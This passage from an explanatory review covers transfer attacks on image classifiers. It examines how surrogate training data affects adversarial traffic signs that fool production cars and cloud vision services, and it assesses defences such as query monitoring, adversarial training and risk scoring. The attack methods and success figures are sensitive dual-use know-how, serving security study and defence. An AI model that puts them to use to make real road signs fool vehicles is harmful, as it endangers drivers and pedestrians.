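Replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO, another collection of everyday photographs, lowered the attack's performance by about 4 points on average, while going from one surrogate encoder to 16 raised it by 21. Huang and colleagues conclude that the encoders matter more than the pictures.

Their study of the patterns supports this. With most encoders the pattern looked vaguely like buildings, but with encoders trained further on aerial photographs it looked like aerial photographs. This happened whether they computed it from aerial photographs or from ImageNet.

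An attacker who downloads such an encoder therefore benefits from data that somebody else collected, which may overlap with the target's training data. Huang and colleagues describe their attack as strictly black-box because none of the nine target encoders was among the surrogates. But their lists show that two of the nine targets and seven of the 16 surrogates were trained on LAION-2B or DataComp, large public collections of captioned web pictures. With 64 surrogates, four of the nine targets shared a named pretraining collection with at least one surrogate. Suya and colleagues grade a pretrained surrogate by the data it was trained on, so under their rule this is at least partial overlap, even if the attacker has never collected a picture.

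ImageNet and MSCOCO are similar, so the experiment doesn't show how different the pictures could be before the choice affected the results. The 89.3% and 82.4% also don't apply to a recogniser like the one in the car, since the targets were general-purpose encoders that had to match German signs to written descriptions. A network trained from scratch on German photographs has less in common with a public encoder. The advantage would probably also shrink for medical scans or a company's internal records, which are rarer on the web.

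An attacker could also generate images instead of collecting them. Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes trained a recogniser on artificial Belgian signs, and it was more accurate on signs from other countries than one trained on real photographs. They didn't test whether it would make a better surrogate.

An attack using pictures from a general image generator would depend on the generator's training data, just as an attack with CLIP depends on CLIP's. If that data included German road signs, an attacker could generate thousands of them and get partial overlap with the target's data. If it included only American signs, generating more pictures would add surrogate data without making it more similar to German signs.

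## Do attacks built on public data work against deployed systems?

Attackers and outside researchers can't see what data a car maker or cloud company used to train its recogniser, so they can only build an attack from public data, try it and count the successes. Published success rates on cars include about 40% and about 7%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the researchers selected and counted their altered signs differently.

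### Targets trained on German signs

In 2018, *DARTS* reported road tests of printed signs against a target the researchers had built themselves. They trained two networks of different designs on GTSRB, made adversarial examples using one and tested them on the other. Their attacker sends the target no queries but has its training data, an assumption the paper acknowledges.

The attacks started from three kinds of picture: ordinary traffic signs (440 altered versions), company logos (140), and blank round signs with added words or shapes (180). *DARTS* calls the attacks on logos and blank signs "out-of-distribution". The term refers to the picture being altered; the surrogate data was still German signs. These attacks are possible because the network must give every picture one of its 43 labels, even a logo. Unaltered logos got low-confidence labels that changed with the view, while successfully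 altered ones consistently got the label the attacker wanted.

The table shows how often the second network gave the wanted label.

| Starting picture | Digital pictures | Simulated viewing conditions | Printed sign, video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 7.1% | 6.1% | 96.7% |
| Logos | 14.3% | 12.6% | 32.7% |
| Blank signs | 3.3% | 6.0% | 97.7% |

The road figures are much higher mainly because the researchers tested only selected signs. They printed two of each kind, choosing ones that had done well against the surrogate in simulations, and the last column gives the better result of the two. That column also counts video frames rather than signs. The car approached from about 25 metres at 16 km/h, and the software classified six frames a second, so three runs gave at most about 100 frames of one sign. An attacker who can choose among many candidates may do well on the road,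 but a typical altered sign rarely transferred.

Woitschek and Schneider (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, also attacked a network trained on GTSRB, but gave their attacker the target's labels instead of its training data. As in the attack by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker grew a data set from a few seed photographs, which were either ten German photographs per class or random everyday ones.

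They simulated 1,000 views of an altered stop sign instead of printing one, varying the angle, colour, size and background noise, and counted how often the target classified it as "speed limit 60". They ran the test once with no limit on the change to the sign and once with a penalty that made the change less visible.

| Surrogate | Seed pictures | Surrogate's accuracy on GTSRB | Read as "60", no limit | Read as "60", less visible change |
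|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | German signs | 98.6% | 95.8% | 70.6% |
| SqueezeNet | German signs | 94.4% | 77.3% | Not reported |
| VGG11 | German signs | 99.7% | 90.8% | Not reported |
| VGG11 | Everyday photographs | 95.2% | 94.8% | 56.3% |
| None (white-box attack) | – | – | 98.2% | 76.4% |

The two VGG11 rows differ only in their seeds, and the surrogate with unrelated seeds did slightly better. Woitschek and Schneider suggest that it happened to learn the "60" class well. The result is encouraging for an attacker without sign photographs, but the 1,000 views all show one altered sign, so they aren't independent trials, and another pair of signs could reverse the order. Both VGG11 networks also started from weights learned on ImageNet, which has its own "street sign" class. For the less visible change, the surrogate with unrelated seeds did worse than the one with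 sign seeds, but those two surrogates also differed in design.

The researchers also covered parts of the stop sign with black rectangles by hand, using the strongest computed changes as a guide. The target then misclassified the sign in 81% of views, compared with 74% and 61% for the less visible changes computed on the two surrogates. It labeled the sign "60" in only 47% of views, so the main advantage of the computed changes was control over which wrong label the target gave.

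### Cars with unknown training data

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) extended the *DARTS* method and tried it on a production car. The team, from the car-electronics supplier Harman, knew nothing about the car's recogniser except its final output. They trained their surrogates on 11,400 GTSRB photographs of eight speed limits, because most commercial systems of the time recognised only speed signs.

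They expected fewer than 5% of their altered signs to transfer. To avoid printing hundreds of them, they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from various positions, and ran the photographs through another network of their own. About 100 candidates fooled that network in more than 90% of the views in which it recognised the unaltered sign. They chose a final set from these by hand, printed it, and drove the car past the signs on a test track for several laps.

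About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, though the paper's text doesn't say how many signs that was. If 40% of all 100 candidates would have worked, that is 40 of the original 1,500, or about 3%, plus any rejected by the television test that would also have fooled the car. The 40% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the success rate for an attacker who can build such a filter, but not for a sign taken straight from a surrogate.

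Some doctored signs made the car's sign recogniser freeze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues hadn't expected this and counted it as a successful attack. They counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed no sign at all, because ignoring a doctored sign is a valid defence.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested hiding attacks, which try to stop a recogniser from noticing a sign, so it counted a missing sign as a success. The study, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, covered four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States.

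The researchers reproduced three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, in which the attacker sent no queries. They used two object detectors as surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which locate signs in a whole camera image as well as identifying them. The detectors were trained to recognize stop signs on MSCOCO and 25 mph signs on ARTS, a traffic-sign data set.

Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, making five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested each pair with every combination of three attacks and two surrogates, and ran each of the 30 resulting tests three times.

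| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop signs, successful combinations | Speed limit signs, successful combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

Two combinations worked, both on the same car and in all three runs. The other 28 failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published transfer rate never worked, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car, without naming the model.

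Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. At 95% confidence, three successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. The overall rate is better established, though it comes from only four cars.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They tested four car models but listed five, without saying which was untested, to protect the manufacturers. The estimate includes the sales of all five brands. If the untested model was the Toyota, the share falls to about 19%. The estimate also assumes that every model of a brand uses the same recogniser.

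### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues also found that some cars store a sign after recognising it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past its earlier position. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically discards a hidden object within about three seconds. The researchers call the longer storage spatial memorisation, because the sign stays stored until the car passes its location.

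This makes hiding a sign harder, because the car needs to recognise it only once during the approach. It makes inventing a sign easier, because one false detection is enough. Let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in the i-th of m periods, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. The success rates for the whole approach are then

hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

inventing = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

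If an attack works 50% of the time in each of five periods, it hides a sign on only 3% of approaches, because it has to work in all five periods. It makes a false sign appear on 97% of approaches, because it has to work in only one. The average success rate over video frames would be 50% in both cases.

The number of periods is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the car normally detects the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. At 30 mph and 30 metres, m is about 2 if storing takes a second and 22 if it takes a tenth of a second. An attack that has a 90% chance of working in each period would hide the sign on 79% of approaches if storing takes a second and 9% if it takes a tenth of a second. The researchers know only that one second is enough, so they average over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second.

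They applied this correction to frame-by-frame results from printed stop signs, first on each attack's original target model and then on six other academic models.

| Attack | Original model, frames | Original model, corrected | Six other models, frames | Six other models, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

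After the correction, RP₂ and FTE look more successful against unfamiliar models than against the models they were made for. This is because the corrected score multiplies success rates across distances, so a low rate at one distance greatly reduces the whole score. On its original model, RP₂ hid every sign beyond 25 metres but only 10% at 5 to 10 metres.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that success in one period is independent of success in the next. Suppose an altered sign goes undetected throughout half of all approaches and is detected throughout the rest. Its success rate is 50% in each period and 50% over the whole approach, but the formula gives about 3% for five periods. The actual drop in success is probably smaller than the corrected figures suggest, though the direction of the effect is right.

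Wang and colleagues consider memory a possible major reason for the failures on commercial cars. Their own car tests give this only limited support. The one car that the attacks fooled does remember signs, while the car that showed no memory resisted all six attacks on it. (Even a brief display of the stop sign may have counted as a failure there, so that car doesn't rule memory out.)

The tests also took place at 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park. A car takes over 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed and less than 4 at 30 mph, so the cars had far more chances to recognise each sign than they would on a road. Some attacks that failed might therefore succeed at normal speeds.

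For SIB, the researchers also measured attacks that make a false sign appear. Against the six other models, these attacks had a corrected success rate of 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for attacks that hide a sign. The researchers didn't try false signs on the four cars, so the 6.67% figure for the cars can't be used to estimate how often false signs would work on them.

### Cloud image services

Tests on cloud services don't involve printing, weather or memory because the attacker uploads the altered picture directly. Papernot and colleagues attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, but had supplied the training data themselves. In 2022, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* targeted four companies' own image recognisers, whose training data was unknown: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun (Alibaba Cloud) and Baidu Cloud.

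The researchers trained surrogates for two tasks. For recognising objects they used about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, and for classifying faces as male or female they used 10,000 pictures from the Adience collection. The surrogates were ResNets of three depths, a VGG-16 and an Inception V3. Combining these with different training methods and nine attacks gave 180 settings. Each setting used 200 starting pictures, for a total of 36,000 altered pictures per task.

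Scoring the answers was difficult because each service has its own set of labels and returns several for each picture. A picture of a baseball might get "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". The researchers listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand and ignored returned labels below a confidence threshold. An attack counted as successful if none of the remaining labels was acceptable. The success rates are fractions of all the altered pictures, so they may include some pictures that a service would have misclassified even without the alteration.

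The table shows the success rates for objects. The values in the two FGSM columns are estimates, calculated by adding coefficients from the study's regressions. The ResNets in that column were trained from scratch, while the VGG-16 was pretrained.

| Service | Average over all ResNet settings | Random noise | FGSM, ResNet | FGSM, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% | 31% | 45% |
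| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% | 27% | 42% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% | 15% | 29% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% | 14% | 30% |

The noise randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers drew new noise up to 1,000 times, stopping when it fooled the surrogate, and didn't use the surrogate's gradient. FGSM also changes every pixel value by 0.1, so the overall size of the change is about the same.

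On all four services, noise beat the estimate for FGSM with a ResNet and fell only 5 to 13 points short of the estimate for FGSM with a VGG-16. Much of the attacks' success may therefore come from damage to the image rather than anything the surrogate learned about the target. The study concludes that the total size of a change, measured as straight-line distance, predicts transfer much better than the largest change to any one pixel.

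The average success rates were lower for faces, between 2.8% and 11.7% depending on the service and on whether the attack made a man look like a woman or the reverse. Google's service wasn't tested on faces because it didn't classify gender.

The researchers tried to improve their small surrogate data sets by adding distorted copies of the pictures and by adding adversarial examples. For objects, neither method raised the average success rate by more than about one percentage point. For faces, adding adversarial examples lowered the rate by about two points. Pretraining made the object surrogates roughly 5% more accurate, but the share of pictures that the services misclassified fell by about two points, while the share that the service and the surrogate gave the same wrong label rose slightly.

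In the regressions for objects, the choice of service explained about 65% of the variation in success rates and the choice of attack another 24%. Pretraining and the two kinds of enrichment together added only 1%. Surrogate data could still matter, because all the versions of the data set came from the same photographs. The study shows that distorting a data set helps little, but it didn't test replacing the data set with pictures from a closer or more distant source.

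Deeper surrogates weren't consistently better or worse. VGG-16 beat VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 by about 8 points on objects, while the three ResNets performed about equally. On faces, the deepest ResNet did about 2 points worse than the shallowest. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* presents this as a correction to the finding by Demontis and colleagues that simple surrogates transfer better. But it measures complexity by network size, which Demontis and colleagues did not, so both results can be true.

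### Separating the data from the other causes

A failed attack on a commercial car could have many causes. The surrogate may have been trained on the wrong data or have the wrong design, the car's software may crop or recolour the image in an unknown way, printing may lose part of the alteration, or distance or lighting may obscure it.

*DARTS* shows that an attack can transfer poorly even when the surrogate and the target have the same training data. Its altered traffic signs fooled the surrogate 54% of the time and the target 7% of the time. The altered images were tested digitally, so the difference must come from the networks' designs or from chance in their training.

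The same study also tested the attacks on the surrogate itself, which isolates the effect of viewing conditions. Simulated changes in angle, brightness and size reduced the success rate for traffic signs from 54% to 37%. On the road, the surrogate gave the two printed signs of each kind the attacker's intended label in 93% of frames for traffic signs and 97% for blank signs, but only 53% for logos. A well-chosen sign can therefore still work when printed and filmed from a distance by a real camera, if the attacker knows the network.

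Morgulis and colleagues' results also suggest that light and distance weren't decisive. Their successful signs worked on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h and at different times of day. If the conditions had determined the outcome, more signs would probably have worked on only some laps. But the researchers can't tell whether the other signs failed because of the surrogate data, the surrogate's design or the car's image processing.

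Wang and colleagues kept the light within a narrow range and confirmed that the cars recognised every unaltered sign, so the signs were visible enough to read. Their experiment with hidden signs shows that the cars have memory, but not how many of the 28 failed combinations would have worked without it. They also used different data sets for stop signs and speed limits, so the attacks' lack of success on speed limits could come from the data, the signs or the cars.

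Among these studies, only Woitschek and Schneider changed the source of the surrogate data while keeping the surrogate's design fixed. They found that this did not weaken the attack, but their attacker had the target's labels, which can make up for unsuitable images. None of the studies isolates the effect of unknown image processing.

None of these researchers drove the same car past two sets of printed signs made using surrogate models that differed only in their training data. Mamede and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for deepfakes, but they used digital images and detectors they had trained themselves.

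## What can a defender do about surrogate data?

The developers of a sign recogniser can't stop anyone from downloading photographs of Belgian signs. They can make those photographs less useful by hiding the recogniser's own data and weights, by blocking or misleading people who send suspicious queries, and by training the recogniser to resist altered pictures. They can also test how well these defences work against attackers with different data.

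### Keeping the data and the model private

Hiding the weights probably helps most, since Mamede and colleagues' attacks on deepfake detectors almost always worked with the target's own weights and usually failed without them. Hiding the training data is less certain to help, because its effect in that experiment depended heavily on which attack was used.

Weights are easier to hide on a company's server than in a product that customers own, such as a car. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), a paper on detecting people who copy models, suggests that developers could use hardware that isolates the model from the rest of the device. The paper assumes that this hardware works and that the attacker can only send queries.

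Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum say in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) that training data typically comes from public sources. This is true of the academic models they tested, but less so of industry. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), and 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Only 6.6% said the data was public. Among those with inaccessible data, 47% used no public data, while about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources.

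Keeping a data set private doesn't stop an attacker from collecting a similar one, so secrecy should help less with road signs, which anyone can film, than with hospital scans.

Fenaux and colleagues also measured the value of keeping secret whether a model has been defended at all, for example by adversarial training. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, 18 of which served as surrogates. The table shows how often ImageNet targets misclassified pictures altered with one of these attacks, VNI-FGSM. The figures include mistakes the targets made without any attack, at a rate of 24% for undefended targets and 28% for defended ones.

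| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker does best by matching the developers' choice. If the developers announce that their model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If they keep quiet, they can choose at random between a defended and an undefended model. Let q be the probability that they use the undefended one. The attacker gains nothing from preferring either surrogate when

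58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy therefore saves the developers 0.34 percentage points, and only if they are willing to use an undefended model about one time in five.

Across nine attacks and two data sets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. Fenaux and colleagues say this supports the idea that transparency can do non-trivial damage to security, but the damage they measured is very small.

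Hiding whether a model is defended helps more if the attacker guesses wrong. On CIFAR-10, the same attack made defended targets misclassify 29% of pictures when the surrogate was also defended, and 16% when it wasn't. But an attacker has good reason to guess that a careful developer has defended the model. In every case where the attacker's best strategy was to mix the two kinds of surrogate, that strategy used a defended one at least 83% of the time.

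Fenaux and colleagues compared models for the same benchmark, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and never varied where the surrogate's data came from, so their experiments don't measure how much a defender gains by keeping training data secret.

### Watching for unusual queries

If outsiders can query the model, its owner can look for customers who seem to be copying it. PRADA, the method proposed by Juuti and colleagues, examines the distances between one customer's queries. For each customer, it would:

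1. compare each new picture with the customer's earlier pictures that received the same label, and record the distance to the nearest one;
2. calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 if the recorded distances follow a bell curve;
3. raise an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

The method assumes that the distances between an ordinary customer's pictures roughly follow a bell curve. The Jacobian method of Papernot and colleagues produces a different pattern because it makes each new picture by moving every pixel of an old one by 0.1. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the straight-line distance between the old and new pictures is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, with small differences where pixels reach the end of their range. Many of the attacker's distances therefore cluster near 2.8.

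Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, and report that it detected every extraction attack published up to then without false alarms. But they assumed that attackers had few natural pictures and had to generate the rest. In the same year, the attackers in *Copycat CNN* and Knockoff Nets sent large numbers of ordinary photographs. *D-ADD* points out that PRADA suits attacks that mix real seed pictures with artificial ones, and uses Knockoff Nets to illustrate PRADA's limits. PRADA also missed some artificial queries, detecting none of the generated digits tested in *ES Attack* (2020), which considered it too slow for a commercial service.

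An attacker may not need enough queries to form a pattern. In another of Juuti and colleagues' experiments, the target had learned from 36,629 GTSRB photographs, and the attacker had photographs of other physical signs from the same collection. With only five photographs per class, or 215 queries, the attacker could train a surrogate whose adversarial examples fooled the target 91% of the time. That many ordinary photographs of traffic signs would hardly look suspicious. However, the adversarial changes were large, at up to 64 out of 255 per pixel value, and any wrong label counted as a success.

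A defender can make a targeted attack harder by returning only labels, without probabilities. With 50 photographs per class, the target classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong label 35% of the time if the attacker had seen its probabilities, and 25% if they had seen only its labels.

A defence called Adaptive Misinformation changes the model's answers instead of raising an alarm. It estimates whether a query comes from outside the training distribution, for example from how confident the model is, and returns a mixture of two predictions:

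answer = (1 − α) × real prediction + α × misleading prediction

The weight α is close to 0 for familiar-looking pictures and close to 1 for unfamiliar ones. The misleading prediction comes from a second network that the developers trained to be wrong. Someone who sends everyday photographs to the German sign recogniser would mostly get false labels, and a surrogate trained on those labels would be a poor copy.

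Some other defences adjust the probabilities but leave the most likely label unchanged. *D-ADD* notes that these offer almost no protection, because an attacker can use the label alone. Adaptive Misinformation avoids this problem because it can change the label too.

A defence that detects unfamiliar pictures and deliberately answers them wrongly can fail if the model responds to them as it does to familiar ones. The eye-disease classifier that Orekondy and colleagues copied was confident about everything, including irrelevant pictures, so a detector that relied on confidence would not have flagged them. Honest users also send unfamiliar pictures. A sign recogniser trained on daytime video might flag every sign at night, and deliberately giving a car the wrong answer would be dangerous. The defence is therefore better suited to an online image service than to a car.

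Both defences have a more basic problem, which Atli and colleagues raised in 2019 in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. They built a detector for Knockoff Nets queries, but argued that a realistic attacker could have natural pictures from the target's own domain and use them to evade it. If attackers and customers send the same kind of picture, a detector can't tell them apart by their pictures. This kind of detector therefore becomes less effective as the surrogate data gets closer to the original distribution.

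In an invented example, a service has 50,000 customers, 20 of whom are copying its model. A detector flags 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers.

| | Copiers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers send unusual pictures | 19 | 500 | 3.7% |
| Copiers send ordinary sign photographs | 0.2 | 500 | 0.04% |

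Even in the first case, closing every flagged account would drive away about 26 honest customers for each copier. In the second, the detector is no better than picking accounts at random. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but wouldn't make copiers easier to tell apart from honest customers.

A limit on the number of queries is cruder, but it works without identifying the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues consider it the main defence against query-based attacks. It would stop someone from sending 60,000 pictures from one account, but not from sending 215. Neither limits nor detectors affect an attacker who trains a surrogate on hand-labelled photographs and makes no queries.

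### Training on adversarial examples from several surrogates

Adversarial training also works against attackers who send no queries. The developers of the German recogniser could train surrogates of several designs on German, Belgian and Croatian photographs, and use them to make the adversarial examples it trains on. The recogniser would then learn to resist changes made using other models.

The deepfake experiments by Serrano and colleagues suggest that this protects against attacks on familiar kinds of pictures but not on new ones. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, the failures of adversarial training depended more on the surrogate's architecture than on the source of its data. Developers who can use only a few surrogates should therefore probably vary the architecture first, at least if the available data sets are as similar as pictures from Bing and Google.

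The attacker can respond by using a surrogate that has also been adversarially trained. *Defense That Attacks* tested this with 36 network designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For the main comparison, the researchers used four small surrogates of each kind to alter 2,000 ImageNet pictures, then tested the pictures on eight larger targets of each kind. The table compares their results with the ImageNet averages from Fenaux and colleagues, converted to accuracy. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

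| Study and largest change per pixel value | Surrogate | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, 4 out of 255 | Ordinary | 42.6% | 70.0% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, 4 out of 255 | Defended | 67.6% | 67.4% |
| *Defense That Attacks*, 16 out of 255 | Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| *Defense That Attacks*, 16 out of 255 | Defended | 26.6% | 13.2% |

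(The defended surrogate in the second row is the one with the median robustness among those Fenaux and colleagues collected.)

In both studies, defended surrogates were better for attacking defended targets, by less than 3 points in one and by 35 in the other. For attacking ordinary targets, they were much worse in the first study and somewhat better in the second.

The amount of adversarial training may explain some of this. The models in *Defense That Attacks* were trained to resist changes of up to 2 out of 255, while Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public collection whose ImageNet models are tested against changes of up to 4 out of 255. Light adversarial training might produce surrogates that work against both kinds of target, while heavier training might make them too different from ordinary models. The two studies also used different attacks, so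 this is only a guess.

*Defense That Attacks* offers an explanation for why defended surrogates transfer well. The researchers used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a model's answer, on a picture of an ostrich. The defended network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Many networks probably recognise an ostrich by its overall shape, so a change that disguises the shape could fool all of them. The explanation is plausible, but a few example pictures are weak evidence for it.

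Whether developers should still use adversarial training depends on how large the attacker's changes can be. In the ImageNet experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, the most damaging combination of attack and surrogate made undefended targets misclassify 71% of pictures and defended targets 36%. The defended targets were about 4 points less accurate on unaltered pictures, so the training looks worthwhile. Adversarial training made targets more vulnerable in *Defense That Attacks*, where an attacker who chose the better kind of surrogate each time would leave ordinary targets with 26.6% accuracy and defended ones with 13.2%. But the attack's changes were eight times as large as those the defended targets had trained on, so this result is a reason to avoid light adversarial training, not all adversarial training.

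*Defense That Attacks* warns that widespread adversarial training could supply attackers with better surrogates. This applies mainly to models whose weights are public, because attackers can't use a private model as a surrogate unless its weights leak. Attackers can already download dozens of defended models from RobustBench, so developers should include some of these among the surrogates they train and test against.

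Both studies used surrogates trained for the same benchmark as the target, so they don't show whether a defended surrogate trained on Belgian signs would keep its advantage against a recogniser for German signs.

### Rating the risk

Developers also have to decide which attacks are worth defending against. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a method that gives each type of attack on a given system a risk score from 0 to 10. One question for the system's owner is how easy it would be for the attacker to find or create a data set similar to the training data. The owner chooses an answer from "very easy" to "very hard", which the method converts to a number between 0 and 1.

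An attack's feasibility is the product of the scores for all the conditions it depends on:

feasibility = score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ

FRAME scores several factors that affect an attack and multiplies the scores together. For an evasion attack with surrogate data and no queries, the factors include access to similar data, knowledge of the model, a way to submit the altered input, and the checks that the system performs on its inputs. If the score for similar data falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the product falls by two thirds, whatever the other scores are. FRAME then takes the logarithm of the product, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the result by the attack's success rate in published experiments and by the harm the attack would do.

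Shapira and colleagues applied the method to a system that ranks product reviews in an online shop. Surrogate data is easy to get there because an attacker can copy thousands of reviews from the shop's pages. The attack with surrogate data had the second-highest score, 5.593. The highest score, 5.984, was for an attack in which the person keeps posting altered reviews and watching where they appear.

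The experts who assessed FRAME rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average, but nobody carried out the attacks to check the rankings. Its method for estimating the benefit of adversarial training also counts the attack's success rate twice. Shapira and colleagues multiply the risk score by the success rate after training, but the original score already includes the success rate before training. In this example, the rate after training is 30%, which reduces the score from 5.593 to 1.678. If the rate before training was 80%, for example, the score should fall to 0.30/0.80 = 37.5% of its old value, or about 2.1.

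The formula for harm also appears to have an error. As printed, it multiplies terms of the form (1 − severity), so greater severity gives a lower total, when according to the text it should give a higher one. The intended formula is probably 1 minus this product.

The more important limitation for surrogate data is that FRAME accounts for how easily an attacker can get similar data, but not for how similar that data would be. Its success rates come from the literature, where many researchers trained the surrogate and the target on matching data. A developer could therefore enter "easy" because Belgian photographs can be downloaded, and get a score based on experiments in which the attacker had German ones.

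The survey by Grosse and colleagues helps identify realistic attackers. They asked how many queries outsiders could send and compared the answers with the number that published attacks need.

| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Model extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 | 9 |
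| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – | – |
| No answer | 19% | – | – |

Most respondents who answered allowed either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number, while most papers assumed a number in between. An attack with 60,000 queries, like those in Knockoff Nets, would have been possible against 17% to 24% of the respondents' systems. About 7% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results, which would leave an attacker entirely dependent on surrogate data. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor its data.

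The survey dates from 2023 and relies on what volunteers said about their own companies, so the exact percentages may not hold now or for AI developers in general. Attackers may also still be able to submit inputs when queries are banned. For example, a car maker may offer no way to test pictures on its classifier, but anyone can put an altered sign beside a road.

### Testing with surrogate data from several sources

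Splitting one data set between the target and the surrogate tests the target only against a well-informed attacker. The developers of the German recogniser could test it against other attackers too by training several surrogates that differ only in their data.

| Surrogate's training data | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|
| German photographs held back from the target's training set | Someone with data from the same distribution |
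| New photographs of German roads | Someone who films the roads where the car drives |
| A public set of Belgian photographs | Someone who downloads a similar set |
| A pooled set from several countries | Someone who doesn't know where the target's data came from |
| Everyday photographs labelled by the target | Someone with queries but no sign photographs |

The number of training pictures, the surrogate's design, the attack and the signs it alters should stay the same in every row. The developers should train each surrogate several times, because *TransferBreaker* found that changing only the random seed can weaken an attack. They should count only pictures that the target classified correctly before the attack. If an attacker could upload many versions of the same picture, the developers should also report how often at least one version works. They should repeat the comparison with other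 attacks, because a data mismatch can weaken some attacks far more than others.

This test takes a lot of work, and the developers can include only the data sets and attacks they think of. If the attack succeeds 30% of the time with German data and 10% with Belgian data, the second figure may be lower only because nobody has yet found a better way to use the Belgian photographs. The developers can use the 10% figure to judge how well the mismatch protects against current attacks, but they should use the 30% figure to decide how much protection the recogniser needs.
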